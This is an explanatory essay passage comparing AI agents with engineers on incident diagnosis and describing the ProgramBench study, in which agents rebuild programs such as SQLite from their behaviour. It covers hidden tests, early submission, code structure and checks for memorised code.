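Direct comparisons between agents and engineers are rare. Grafana Labs' *A tale of two incident responses* describes an incident in which the company's AI assistant found the root cause in eight minutes, 20 minutes before the on-call engineers did. Grafana Labs sells the assistant and chose the example. The incident shows that an agent can diagnose a problem faster than engineers, but not how often that happens or whether the agent reasoned as the engineers did.

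*ARFBench* (Xie, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) compared models and human experts on one part of diagnosis, reading metrics. It used 750 multiple-choice questions about 63 real incidents at the monitoring company Datadog, such as whether a graph showed something abnormal or whether one metric changed before another. GPT-5 answered 62.7% correctly. The leading models and the experts made substantially different mistakes, which suggests that models and experts read the graphs differently. Picking the right answer whenever either the model or the expert had given it would give 87.2% accuracy, but no real team could reach that figure just by combining answers, because nobody would know in advance which answer to believe.

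### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

Reproducing an entire program requires an agent to learn much more than root cause analysis, where it can succeed by naming one component out of a few dozen. In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 working programs and their documentation but not their source code. The programs ranged from 212 lines of code to about 2.7 million, and included widely used software such as the database SQLite and the video converter FFmpeg. For each one, the agent had to write a program that behaved the same way, in any programming language. It could run the original on any input, but could not decompile it or use the internet.

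The researchers checked the result with hidden tests, typically about 770 per program. They had created these using another agent that could see the source code and tried to exercise as much of it as possible. They found no tests that relied on undocumented options, but *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* argues that not every tested behaviour is discoverable, and gives the biology tool seqtk as an example. A failed test may therefore concern behaviour that no reasonable series of queries would have revealed.

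None of the nine models tested by May 2026 reproduced any program completely. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests for 3% of the programs. Within a week, Lieret (2026) announced that GPT-5.5 had fully solved the first task, writing its solution in C at one reasoning setting and in Python at another. Claude Fable 5 is difficult to assess because *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that requests to it fell back to another model on every ProgramBench task. Newer models have succeeded on a different kind of unfamiliar system. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had each, without human help, taken over a hardened simulated company network that had no active defenders.

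In 98.1% of runs, the May agents chose to submit their program rather than running out of time, although they could still have compared it with the original. Like some of the players in Model Auditor, they stopped investigating before their model of the system was good enough. GPT-5.4 used a median of 17 commands per task, wrote nearly all its code in one edit, and in 39.5% of runs never changed a file after creating it. The Claude models kept querying the original as they wrote. But using more commands did not guarantee a better result. Opus 4.7 came close to a full solution more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6, although it used a median of 157 commands and Sonnet used 868.

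Yang and colleagues also compared the structure of the original programs with that of the rebuilt programs that passed at least 75% of the tests. The rebuilt programs had a median of 1,173 lines in three files, while the originals had 3,068 lines in 15 files. For the four models the researchers examined more closely, the rebuilt programs had 10% to 29% as many functions as the originals, and their functions were usually longer.

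This shows that the agents did not recover the original architecture, but they didn't need to. Many different programs can produce the same behaviour, so queries alone can't reveal how the original developers divided the code into files. Some of the missing code probably also handled cases the agents had overlooked. The new program's structure is therefore poor evidence of how well an agent understood the old one. The hidden tests are better evidence because they check predictions about inputs the agent may never have tried. A program that passes most of them must capture many of the original's rules.

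The agents may not have learned all of those rules from queries. The programs are open source and often popular, so a model may have seen the code in training. To test for memorised code, Yang and colleagues had the agents rebuild the programs in a different language from the original. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 did noticeably worse, the three GPT models improved by 4.2% each, and the other four models changed little. Memorised source code therefore can't explain most of the results, though it may have helped the two Opus models. But a model trained on discussions of SQLite can remember how SQLite behaves and reproduce that behaviour in any language. Ruling out such knowledge would require testing agents on programs that nobody has published or discussed.
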